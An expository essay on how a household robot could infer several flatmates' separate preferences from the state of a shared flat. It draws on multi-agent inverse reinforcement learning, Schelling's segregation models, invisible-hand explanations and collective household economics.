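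In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the algorithm knows what each demonstrator wanted. This is closer to the flat, where the robot does not know what errand Ben was on. They also tried the frame-and-task split almost exactly as Shah and colleagues had described it, giving each demonstrator a personal reward plus a shared penalty. In gridworlds with 20 goals and 10 squares that agents could enter only a limited number of times, this method broke the limits, even when the researchers supplied the personal rewards.

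They prove that a common penalty with the right effect may not exist. For example, suppose a flat has a rule of two loads of washing a week, and each load is worth 3 units to Alice and 10 to Ben. A penalty of 5 units a load would stop Alice from washing anything and would not deter Ben. The limit is the same for both, but the penalty needed to enforce it depends on how much each wants to wash. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the penalty separately for each task.

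Lindner and colleagues propose a method that uses no penalties. If several ways of behaving each respect the limits, so does any mixture of them, where a mixture means averaging their expected effects. The algorithm therefore allows every mixture of the behaviour it has seen and nothing else. In a driving simulator, it learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to go straight on. It stayed within the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When it could find no acceptable way to drive, it stopped before the junction. The methods based on reward inference mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

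The algorithm doesn't have to work out what each driver wanted or tell the drivers apart, so agreement does make attribution unnecessary here. But it assumes that every demonstrator was safe. If Ben sometimes knocks things over, the algorithm mixes his behaviour with everyone else's, and the robot learns that some breakage is acceptable.

A household robot doesn't need to know who made a feature of a room if everyone who might have made it shares the preference behind it, and Alice shares it too. The landlord, Ben and three former tenants might all like beige while Alice hates it. The makers' activities must also have varied enough that the common pattern isn't an accident of their routines. If nobody in the flat ever had a reason to go out on the balcony, the robot may wrongly conclude that the balcony is off limits.

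Intact plates probably pass these tests in most homes, but the arrangement of a kitchen does not. Fashae and colleagues asked people to organise the same household objects in a kitchen and a living room, then compared each pair of arrangements. They divided the number of placements two people shared by the number of different placements either of them made, so a perfect match scores 1 and no match scores 0. The average was 0.27. If each person placed every object, two people put only about four objects in ten in the same place. It made little difference whether they started from scratch or modified an existing layout. So who arranged a shelf matters a good deal. A robot can rely on the preferences most people share, but it learns least about Alice in particular from them, because it could have learned the same thing from the plates in almost any kitchen.

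### Watching several people at once

A robot that had lived in the flat for a month would have more evidence. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers a separate reward function for each of several interacting agents from a record of their behaviour. Each step of the record lists the state, each agent's action and, directly or by implication, the next state. According to Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first work to extend inverse reinforcement learning to several agents dates from 2010.

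Inferring preferences is harder with several people than with one because the best thing for Alice to do depends on what Ben does. If Ben always cooks, Alice's failure to cook is poor evidence that she dislikes cooking. Many methods therefore assume that the agents are in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi show that a single equilibrium can reveal very little. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare. The observer sees both choose the stag, and can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other stayed with the stag. The payoffs when both hunt hares could be anything, and so could a hunter's payoff for pursuing the stag alone.

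The equilibrium methods often assume as well that every agent knows what the others want. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, object that people who have just met do not know this, and work it out as they go. Their algorithm, MIRL-ToM, tries to reconstruct that process. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' name for the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others.) It starts with a list of profiles, each a rough guess at what a teammate might care about. After each action, it updates the probability of every profile:

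new probability of a profile ∝ probability of the action under that profile × old probability

This gives an estimate of what Alice would have believed about Ben at each moment. The algorithm then infers Alice's reward function much as a single-agent method would, except that it simulates Ben according to those beliefs. It searches for weights under which Alice, given those beliefs, would have behaved as she did. Then it does the same for Ben.

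Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue mission with two agents. A Medic could search, treat victims, wait and call for help. An Explorer could search and respond to calls. Both had to be in the same place at the same time to evacuate a victim. The researchers chose the true reward weights, generated 16 runs of 25 steps each, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the weights. They varied what the algorithm assumed about each agent's beliefs. In one condition, it assumed that each agent always knew the other's true goals. In another, it assumed that each always believed the other had the opposite goals. In two more, the algorithm had to infer the beliefs from a list of three profiles, and only one of the lists included the true profile.

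When each agent always believed that its teammate had the opposite goals, the weights never settled. They did settle in the other conditions, where the behaviour was recovered much more accurately than the weights. The table gives the Medic's results when the list contained only three teammates: a random one, one who cared only about the task, and one who cared only about the social side of the mission.

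| Medic's action | True weight | Inferred weight | Times per run with true weights | Times per run with inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Treat a victim | 0.19 | 0.29 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Evacuate | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.26 | 8.97 | 7.78 |
| Call for help | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.78 | 4.44 |

An agent with the inferred weights behaves roughly as the real Medic did. But the real Medic's weight on evacuating people was about twenty times its weight on waiting, while the inferred weights are almost equal. The Medic spent a lot of time waiting, partly because it could not evacuate anyone without the Explorer. A home robot might make the same mistake by seeing Alice wait outside the bathroom each morning and concluding that she likes standing in the corridor.

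For both agents, the list without the truth gave behaviour closer to the original than the list with it, though Wu and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. In a further experiment, the simulated agents actually started out ignorant of each other's goals, and the algorithm again reproduced their behaviour closely. Wu and colleagues used simulated agents throughout because they could not have checked the inferred weights against the true ones with real people. They present this work as a step to take before trying human data.

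Preferences are also harder to infer when people care about each other. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) splits each agent's reward into what the agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to others. The paper shows that even an observer who knows how altruistic everyone is cannot determine what each agent wants for itself without seeing the agents in more than one group. To find out whether Ben likes neat shoes or likes pleasing Alice, the robot would have to see him living with someone else.

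### From labelled behaviour back to a bare state

All of these methods require data on who did what. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) keeps each agent's label in the training data so that the algorithm can learn each reward function from that agent's point of view, which matters most when agents have different roles. On its first morning in the flat, the robot has only a row of shoes, without labels, actions or a sequence of states.

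In principle, the formula for two people could fill the gap by considering every possible record, but the number of records grows quickly. If each person chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, one person has about ten million possible sequences of actions and two people have about 95 trillion. RLSP does not have to go through them one by one, but it had to list every state of its small worlds, and a second person multiplies the number of states too. Even with unlimited computing power, the robot would need a model of what Alice expected of Ben at every step of a past it never saw.

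No work published between 2024 and October 2026 appears to infer several people's reward functions from a single state. Recent research on multi-agent reward inference mostly addresses other problems. *MA-UITD* (2026) attaches each agent's reward to the state that the group reaches instead of to the actions it takes, which seems closer to inferring rewards from a single state, but it still models agents acting together step by step. It looks for rewards that are compatible with the behaviour and does not claim to find the true ones. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which starts from demonstrations, also has a more limited aim. It shows that recovering the exact reward from one fixed pair of strategies can be impossible, and aims instead for a reward that would lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour.

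*MARPLE* (2024), a benchmark of household whodunits, may be the closest match to the robot's problem. Two simulated agents each do an everyday job, such as the laundry or getting a snack, and the system being tested must judge which of them was more likely to have caused a particular state, such as the laundry being on. Each puzzle uses a state that occurs in only one agent's history, so there is exactly one culprit, as with the thermostat. The system also needs a model of how each agent behaves and evidence from part of what happened. It therefore starts with the agents' habits and has to identify only the culprit, whereas the robot in Alice's flat would have to work out both the habits and the culprit from the same shoes.

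In *Whose Is This?* (2026), a simulated household robot infers who owns each object in a shared home from how several people use, move and share it. The robot allows for joint owners and asks when it is unsure. The test objects include some that only one person uses, some that others borrow, and some that several people use about equally often. Knowing the owner helps a robot that is about to throw something away, but ownership is a poor guide to taste, because Alice may own the armchair that Ben wanted.

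## Which features did nobody choose?

A feature may have no maker or owner to find. In Alice's flat, some features come from dust and daylight, some from clumsiness or forgetting, and some from hundreds of small choices that people made for other reasons. A robot that assumes people caused every feature, and did so on purpose, will mistake all of these for signs of what someone wanted.

### Dust and air

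A robot may be able to tell dusty vases from clean ones without knowing that dust settles by itself. Rohin Shah has pointed out that if such a robot found a dusty vase, it would infer that Alice actively wants it dusty.

Some invented figures show how quickly this error grows. Suppose a vase that nobody touches for a month is dusty with probability 0.95 if Alice doesn't care about dust, and close to 1 if she wants it dusty. For a robot that knows this, a dusty vase is very weak evidence that Alice likes dust, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 to 1. A robot that thinks vases stay clean until somebody dirties them might put the probabilities at 0.01 if she is indifferent and 0.9 if she wants dust, a ratio of 90 to 1. If it started out believing that one person in a thousand likes dust, seeing the vase raises its probability that Alice does to about 8%. Seeing a dusty lamp and a dusty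 bookshelf then raises it above 99%, because the robot makes the same mistake about each object and counts each one as new evidence.

Knowing about dust also makes a *clean* vase informative. With the same figures, an untouched vase would be clean only 5% of the time, so somebody has probably been dusting it.

Shah and colleagues point out that people want the air, including the air in the flat, to contain oxygen, but that it does so in spite of human action. RLSP would miss this preference. Shah adds that it might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since they have been putting it there. The air suits people because evolution adapted them to it.

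Everybody cares about oxygen, though nobody chose for it to be there. When no one's preferences could have affected a feature, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing the feature leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. The robot therefore needs to believe already that people need oxygen. Shah and colleagues think this problem has limited relevance to household robots but may become important for more capable systems, which might be able to change things that no person could.

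Alice's bedroom gets the morning sun, but no tenant or landlord arranged that, so it isn't evidence of whether she likes it. A robot that treated that lack of evidence as indifference might block the window with a tall bookcase. To find out whether she cares about the sun, it would have to look at things she does control, such as a desk she has pushed against the window or the extra rent she pays for an east-facing room.

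### Spills, umbrellas and boxes

People can cause accidents without wanting the results. A carpet might have a coffee stain because Alice tripped. RLSP assumes that Alice always chooses her actions, though noisily, so the algorithm has to treat the stain as the result of something she was fairly willing to do, unless the dynamics include some chance that a full cup tips over. If they do, a fresh stain is evidence of little more than somebody in the flat drinking coffee.

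A visitor forgot her umbrella behind the door. She still wants it, but she didn't mean to leave it there, so its position doesn't show how anyone wants the hallway to look. If the robot concluded that nobody wanted the umbrella and threw it out, it would be making the same mistake as with the sunlight.

Moving boxes are a harder case, because Alice chose to pack every one of them but did not choose to keep her living room full of them. RLSP wrongly infers that the boxes are her goal because it assumes that her plan ends when the robot arrives. According to Shah, the designers took this assumption from a method for learning from demonstrations, where it is much more reasonable, and noticed the mistake only when they were nearly finished.

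A robot can do better if it considers what might come next. Suppose that Alice moves house once in ten years, so any given week has about a 1 in 500 chance of being the last before a move, and that one person in 10,000 likes living among packed boxes. If a room full of boxes is equally likely in either case, an upcoming move is 20 times as probable as a love of boxes. A robot that assumes Alice has already finished her plan doesn't consider the move, so it concludes that she loves boxes.

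Dough rising under a cloth and a half-painted wall raise the same problem because each is an unfinished stage of someone's plan. Shah and colleagues note that people often make long plans with smaller plans inside them, and that an algorithm that observes only part of a plan may infer bad rewards. They did not know how serious this would be outside their gridworlds.

### Patterns that nobody aimed at

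Alice and Ben keep their mugs in one deep cupboard. Each of them puts a washed mug back at the front, because that is the easiest place to reach. After a few weeks, the mugs are roughly in order of use, with the rarely used ones at the back. Neither Alice nor Ben has thought about the order, although it looks as if somebody sorted the mugs.

Whole societies work partly like this. In the eighteenth century, Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not realise he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson also warned against crediting legendary founders with plans they probably never had.

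*Kinds of Order in Society* (Hayek, 1981), first published in the 1960s, criticizes the ancient habit of dividing everything into the natural and the conventional. Language, money and markets belong to neither group, because they depend on what people do but nobody intended their order. Hayek compares such orders to the pattern iron filings form around a magnet. Someone who knows the rules the filings follow can predict the pattern's general shape, but not where each filing will end up.

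The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed explanations of this kind in 1978 and called them invisible-hand explanations, after Adam Smith's phrase. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes how her main type works. The explanation starts with individuals whose ordinary beliefs and goals do not concern the overall pattern. They act on those goals, which changes everybody's circumstances, then act again in the new circumstances, and so on until the pattern is complete.

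Ullmann-Margalit required that the individuals neither foresee nor intend the pattern. Curren thinks this is too strict. A trader might foresee the price of beets and even try to cause it, but if he is too small to affect the price, his foresight and effort don't explain it. Curren requires only that nobody combines the foresight, effort and power to bring the pattern about. Curren's condition is more useful for a robot. Ben may have noticed the mugs becoming sorted and been pleased, but the cupboard would look the same if he hadn't, so the order isn't evidence that he was pleased.

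People can even want an outcome and get it without having planned how it came about. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, retells La Fontaine's fable of three lazy sons whose father tells them that treasure is buried in his land. They dig up the whole field and find no treasure, but they grow rich from the harvest because they have turned the soil so well. The sons did want wealth, but a robot that saw only the well-dug field would probably infer, wrongly, that they were devoted to farming.

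### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The best-known model of an unintended pattern is about where people live. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how far anyone could infer individual preferences from a city's segregation. In the simplest version in Schelling (1971), *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line represent people of two types. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own type. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this demand, without planning ahead.

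At the start, 26 of the 70 residents are dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone is content, and the line forms six solid blocks averaging about 12 members each. More than 80% of neighbours are now of the same type. The residents' preferences did not require this sorting, since a line alternating between stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

The sorting goes so far because each move affects other people. When a star leaves a mixed area, the stars who stay have one fewer neighbour of their own type, and some become dissatisfied. The star's arrival makes the new area more attractive to other stars and less attractive to zeros.

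Schelling then used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with about 30% of the squares empty. A resident's neighbours were now the people in the eight surrounding squares, and dissatisfied residents moved to the nearest suitable empty one. He did this by hand and advised readers to try it with pennies and nickels. The table shows how the results depended on what the residents wanted.

| What each resident wants | Neighbours of own type at the end | Residents with no neighbours of the other type |
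|---|---|---|
| About a third of neighbours alike | Under 60% | Not reported |
| At least half alike, moves starting from a corner | About 90%, counting the resident | Two-thirds |
| At least half alike, moves starting from the centre | 80% to 83% | About 40% |
| Three alike in the eight surrounding squares, and no view about the others | Just over 75% | 38% |

In the random arrangement that led to the second and third results, about half of a resident's neighbours were of the same type, and only about one resident in ten had no neighbours of the other type.

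If an AI sees the final board and assumes that all the residents got the surroundings they wanted, it will conclude that they want 80% or 90% of their neighbours to be like themselves, when they would have settled for half. It might also conclude that they dislike the other type. But the residents in the last line of the table treat neighbours of the other type exactly like empty squares, and their board is about as segregated as the one in the line above. Residents might even prefer mixed surroundings, provided they were not outnumbered, and still end up in the middle of a block of their own type.

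The AI could also misjudge which group cares more if it looked only at who lived next to whom. In one run, the stars were nearly twice as demanding as the zeros, but they ended with 2.5 neighbours of their own type for each one of the other, compared with 2.0 for the zeros. The figures had to be close, because every star beside a zero is also a zero beside a star. The difference in demands was easier to see in the empty squares, which made up 37% of the zeros' territory but only 17% of the stars', because the stars had packed themselves together.

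Schelling concludes that one usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns. But his model does not show that nobody intended the segregation of a real city. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and suggested that individual choice might rank only third among the causes as a matter of social concern. *The Schelling Model*, a page of research notes begun in 2012, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as America practised it. A real city's map may look like Schelling's because landlords, banks and councils wanted the city segregated.

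### Does it last because people like it?

A pattern can survive even if people don't prefer it, though its survival may look like evidence that they do. Schelling mentions typewriter keyboards, screw threads and the side of the road on which people drive as things that can perpetuate themselves even when they are inefficient. Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on early events, perhaps trivial ones, that later choices reinforce.

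The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the most famous example in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Each choice was sensible, but David argued that together they locked everyone into an inferior layout. He cited US Navy tests from the 1940s suggesting that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would pay for itself within ten days.

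Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. They criticised the design of the Navy tests and pointed out that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his layout, seemed to have been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 had found no case for retraining. They also argued that QWERTY had faced real competition from other keyboards in its early years. If they are right, its survival is some evidence that it works about as well as the alternatives, and it can no longer serve as the main example of a market stuck with a bad product.

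Their objection to David's evidence seems strong, but a robot buying Alice a keyboard hardly needs to settle the dispute. On either account, she types on QWERTY mainly because she learned it and shops sell it. The robot should buy her one for those reasons, but should not conclude that she likes having the Q next to the W.

The dispute does affect how much weight the robot should give to the survival of arrangements in general. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, distinguishes an aggregative model, in which individual actions add up to a pattern, from an evolutionary one. In the evolutionary model, as Curren describes it, something like natural selection keeps the institutions that serve a society well. Hopi rain ceremonies, for example, might have lasted because they regularly brought a scattered people together. Ullmann-Margalit argues that conservatives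 who invoke the invisible hand against social planners are confusing the two models. Schelling's blocks last because no single resident gains by moving, which doesn't show that they serve anybody well. An arrangement's survival is evidence of its usefulness only if some process has been removing useless arrangements, and Curren doubts that evolutionary explanations work for societies in the way their defenders suppose.

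### Simulating the alternatives

A robot can check whether a pattern expresses anyone's wishes by working out what would have happened if people had wanted different things. It starts with several hypotheses about what people want, including that nobody cares about the pattern. For each, it simulates the past using the dynamics and the rules of interaction, meaning who acts when, what they can see and where they can go. It then compares how often each hypothesis leads to something like the observed state. If the frequencies are about the same, the pattern is no evidence for any of the hypotheses.

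"Something like" matters because, as with Hayek's filings, the exact positions depend on details that the robot will never know. Schelling got two different maps from the same starting board and the same preferences by changing the order of moves. The robot should therefore compare general properties, such as the share of like neighbours and the location of the empty squares. On Schelling's board, this comparison would count against the hypothesis that residents wanted only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. It would also count against the hypothesis that they set an upper limit on like neighbours, because in his trials such preferences tended to spread the minority out in lines and leave patches of empty squares. It would not show whether residents refused to be outnumbered or only wanted three of their own type nearby.

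For the mugs, the comparison can be done by hand. If Alice and Ben always put a washed mug back at the front, one mug is ahead of another whenever they have used it more recently. So if they use the blue mug nine times as often as the green one, the blue mug will be ahead 90% of the time, whether or not either of them likes an orderly cupboard. But suppose the robot finds a souvenir mug at the very front, and can tell from its spotless inside that they use it for perhaps one coffee in a hundred. Habit alone would put it there 1% of the time. If one of them likes to have it on show, the figure might be 80%. The likelihood ratio would then be 80 to 1 in favour of somebody having chosen that spot, though it could as easily have been Ben as Alice.

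## When can the state not show whose preference it reflects?

More evidence like the souvenir mug might eventually show whether Alice or Ben wanted the mug on display, or no amount of such evidence might be enough. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) distinguish these two cases in *The Economics of the Family*. An inference problem comes from scarce or noisy data and shrinks as data accumulate. An identifiability problem remains even with perfect data, because different explanations predict exactly the same observations.

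### One equation, three unknowns

Suppose Alice and Ben have agreed on a temperature for the living room. Alice would choose a, Ben would choose b, and w is the weight that their agreement gives to Alice's wish. The thermostat setting is then

t = w·a + (1 − w)·b

The robot reads 20°C. Here are some of the explanations that fit.

| Explanation | w | Alice wants | Ben wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have equal say and meet in the middle | 0.5 | 18°C | 22°C |
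| Alice has most of the say | 0.75 | 19°C | 23°C |
| They agree | Anything | 20°C | 20°C |
| Alice decides alone | 1 | 20°C | Anything |
| Ben decides alone | 0 | Anything | 20°C |

The robot has one equation with three unknowns. Reading the thermostat every morning for a year would only give it the same equation 365 times. It does learn that Alice and Ben can't both want 22°C, because a compromise can't lie outside the range of their two wishes. But it can't tell whether Alice would like the room warmer or cooler.

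A robot that uses Bayes' rule will still assign probabilities to all these explanations, but the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. If it reports that Alice probably wants 18°C, that conclusion comes from its prior assumptions.

This hardly matters while both flatmates are at home, because the robot should leave the thermostat alone whichever explanation is right. It starts to matter when Ben goes away and the robot has to heat the flat only for Alice.

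### Exchanging Alice and Ben

The mug raises a different problem. Suppose Alice and Ben use the cupboard equally often, can reach the same shelves and have the same habits. Then for any two sets of preferences x and y,

p(s₀ | θ_A = x, θ_B = y) = p(s₀ | θ_A = y, θ_B = x)

If one flatmate likes the mug on show and the other doesn't care, swapping their preferences changes none of the robot's predictions. A robot that starts at 50:50 on which flatmate likes it will therefore stay there, however many cupboards it inspects. It may become certain that one person in the flat likes souvenirs on display without learning who. The thermostat has the same symmetry when w is 0.5, since preferences for 18°C and 22°C give the same compromise whichever person holds which.

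### Preferences and the way people act on them

In the thermostat equation, a and b are preferences, and w is part of the procedure that turns preferences into a setting. The robot sees only the resulting setting, so it can always explain that setting with different preferences by changing w to compensate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity exists even for one person living alone.

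They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Their observer has much more information than the robot, because it knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every possible state. Their first theorem is that *any* reward function is compatible with this behaviour, given a suitable planner. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

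Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when there are too many, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In Alice's case, they would be that she wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, that she wants at each moment to do exactly what she does, and that she hates what she does and always picks the worst option. Each is little longer than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to generate the behaviour.

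Sensible explanations also have a reversed version that predicts the same behaviour. If Alice likes 20°C and is fairly good at getting what she likes, the reversed version is that she dislikes 20°C and is fairly good at getting what she dislikes. The program for the reversed version is only slightly longer.

These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could contrive one in which the right answer is the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that the sensible explanation would have to specify the exact size of every human bias, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image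 result does not depend on this conjecture.

The theorem does not rule out further assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and no observation can supply them. RLSP's assumption that Alice is noisily rational is one example.

Such assumptions can reverse a conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The paper's model allows for people who set out for the café but give in when they pass the doughnut shop, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Even with temptation included, a short walk often has several explanations. Someone who takes a detour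 might be avoiding the doughnuts, or might be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

For a shared flat, the robot needs assumptions about how Alice acts on her preferences, how Ben acts on his, and how they settle their differences.

### Two cartons of milk

Alice and Ben may never have agreed on an arrangement. The robot opens the fridge and finds two cartons of milk, one labelled Alice and one labelled Ben. It knows who put each carton there. Perhaps both flatmates like having their own milk. Or perhaps both would rather share, but neither wants to be the only one sharing, because the other would drink the milk and not replace it. In either case, neither would gain by being the only one to start sharing, so separate cartons are an equilibrium.

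The same problem arose with the stag hunters, whose joint choice revealed little about their payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi work with the feasible reward set, which contains every combination of reward functions that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. In the milk example, this set includes reward functions for flatmates who would love to share as well as for flatmates who would hate it.

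One way to shrink the set would be to demand that the reward functions fit every equilibrium of the true game. But an observer usually sees only one, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general. They turn instead to players who choose with some randomness, as RLSP's Alice does, and treat the resulting equilibrium as unique. (This needs enough randomness. Nearly perfect choosers in a stag hunt can still settle on either animal.)

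Randomness helps the observer because how often a hunter chooses an option depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. In one example, the hunters have the same payoffs but different, known degrees of randomness, and they choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. From this the observer can work out that switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag lowers a hunter's payoff by 3 units, and that switching to the stag while the other hunts the hare lowers it by about 1. The observer still can't recover the payoffs themselves. If the hunters had been equally random and had behaved identically, their choices would have given the observer only one equation instead of two.

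More generally, Alice's behaviour reveals only the average reward she expects from each of her actions, given what Ben tends to do. If each of them has five possible actions, her reward function has 25 entries per state, one for each combination. The frequencies of her five actions supply only four independent numbers. Freihaut and Ramponi can determine the rewards up to an additive constant if each reward is the sum of one part for each player's action and the players' interests are exactly opposed, but few flatmates meet those conditions. When the data don't single out an answer, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) computes the whole set of feasible rewards rather than choosing one.

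The robot could settle for a reward function that is good enough to act on, which is the aim of *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. The paper studies games where a leader commits to a strategy and a noisily rational follower responds, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In some of these games, if the leader only watches the follower respond to one fixed strategy, its loss from acting on the learned reward may stay above a fixed amount even with unlimited observations. The proof constructs one such game, so a fixed strategy may still be enough in others. If the leader varies its strategy to draw out informative responses, its loss can shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The robot may therefore learn less about Ben from a thousand mornings of the same arrangement than from fewer mornings on which Alice did different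 things.

### What household budgets reveal

Economists met the problem of the shared flat in surveys of household spending, which often record what a couple bought but not who wanted it. According to Browning and colleagues, economists have known for over a century that a complete record of one person's purchases at different prices and incomes would reveal that person's preferences. For a long time, most economists treated couples the same way, as if the two people had one set of preferences.

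Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this with Canadian expenditure surveys. If one person chooses rationally, a rise in the price of tea changes purchases of coffee by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes purchases of tea, once the shopper is compensated for the lost buying power. The data fit this symmetry for people living alone but not for couples. Couples' spending also depended on which partner had the money, which means they did not pool their incomes.

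Their alternative, the collective model, gives each partner separate preferences and assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that neither partner could do better without the other doing worse. Such a household acts as if it maximized

μ × u_A + u_B

where u_A and u_B measure how well each partner does, and μ, like w in the thermostat equation, measures Alice's say relative to Ben's. The data on couples did not reject this model. But the assumption of efficiency is doing some work. It excludes the flatmates who both want to share their milk and don't, so an economist who found two cartons would conclude that they don't both prefer sharing.

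Economists can use the collective model to recover individual preferences only if something changes μ. They look for distribution factors, which affect who has more say but not what anybody wants or what the household can afford. Relative income is one candidate. Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found in *Income and Outcomes* that spending on each partner in childless Canadian couples depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages. With no distribution factor and no variation in prices, economists can learn nothing from household totals about who wants what.

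A good that the survey can assign to one person helps a great deal. The usual example is clothing. Here is how it works, with invented figures and the assumption that all goods are for private use. When the household spends £100 more, Alice's spending on clothes rises by £6 and Ben's by £4. When some of Ben's income shifts to Alice and the total stays the same, hers rises by £3 and his falls by £4. Clothes respond to each change only through the amount of money that reaches each person. So for Alice, £100 more for the household has twice the effect of the shift, and for Ben the two effects are equal in size. The only solution is that about £67 of each extra £100 goes to Alice and £33 to Ben, and that the shift moves £33 from him to her. The calculation does not assume that they like clothes equally. (With these figures, Alice spends 9% of any extra money on them and Ben 12%.)

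Once the economist knows how money moves between the partners, the same reasoning works for goods that can't be assigned to either of them, such as food. It shows how each partner's share of the budget changes but not how large it is, so Alice's share of the original budget remains unknown. Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013), in *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, identified the shares themselves from how each family member's spending on a good like clothing varies with income and family size. They used this method to study how much reached wives and children in poor households in Malawi. The method restricts how people's preferences may differ, but *Identification of Random Resource Shares in Collective Households Without Preference Similarity Restrictions* (2017) later showed a way to drop the assumption of similar tastes.

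If no good can be assigned to one person, the two people's labels can again be swapped. Browning and colleagues report a proof that three goods and one distribution factor are usually enough to recover two people's spending patterns, though still not their levels or which pattern belongs to which person. Observing spending on one good that is certainly Alice's, such as a coat, could settle which pattern is hers.

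They also point out that if μ never changes, the household behaves like a single decision-maker, and its members' preferences are impossible to separate even with assignable goods. Preferences are easier to separate when the balance of power shifts, as the thermostat example shows. Suppose that Alice starts working from home, her say rises from a half to three-quarters, and the setting falls from 20°C to 19°C. If the robot knows both weights, it has two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is that Alice wants 18°C and Ben 22°C. If it knows only that her say has grown, it still learns that she likes the room cooler than he does.

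### When flatmates rub off on each other

So far, Alice's preferences have been her own. But she may be tidy because Ben is, and Ben because she is. Let y be how tidy each of them is on a scale from 0 to 10, g how tidy each would be if the other had no influence, and β the strength of that influence:

y_A = g_A + β × y_B and y_B = g_B + β × y_A

The robot finds that both are at 8. If β is 0, both are naturally tidy, with g at 8. If β is 0.5, each has a g of only 4, and if β is 0.75, each has a g of 2. The same spotless flat could belong to two tidy people or to two rather untidy people who make each other tidier.

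Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem and compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. No number of observations will show which one moves the other, or whether something else moves both, unless the observer knows something about optics and people.

Manski's own analysis concerns data on many groups, such as schools or, in this case, flats. In his basic model, a person's behaviour depends on the group's average behaviour and on some personal characteristics, and the groups have no hidden differences that affect behaviour. Even then, nobody can measure the group's influence in two common situations. In the first, everybody in a group has the same characteristics. If free time makes people tidy and flatmates always have equal amounts of it, nobody can separate the effect of Alice's own free time from the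 effect of living with someone who has just as much. In the second, the average amount of free time is the same in every flat. Every flat is then equally tidy on average, so comparing flats cannot reveal whether Alice's tidiness depends on Ben's. The influence is measurable only when group membership and personal characteristics are moderately related.

All this assumes that the observer knows who influences whom. Manski shows that the observer cannot learn this from data on behaviour alone either. For example, Alice might be copying her sister instead of Ben. Manski thought this was why economists and sociologists could disagree so strongly about social influence for so long. He names two other sources of evidence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, and people's own explanations of why they do things.

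An accident can sometimes serve as an experiment. Suppose Ben breaks his arm, which lowers his own tidiness, g_B, from 4 to 1. If β is 0.5, Ben's observed tidiness falls from 8 to 4 and Alice's falls from 8 to 6. If β is 0, Alice's stays at 8. So the robot can estimate β by dividing the change in her observed tidiness by the change in his. The estimate is wrong, though, if Alice responds to the injury directly, for instance by tidying up on Ben's behalf.

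### What breaks the tie

The broken arm works because it treats Alice and Ben differently. Four other kinds of difference are common in a shared flat.

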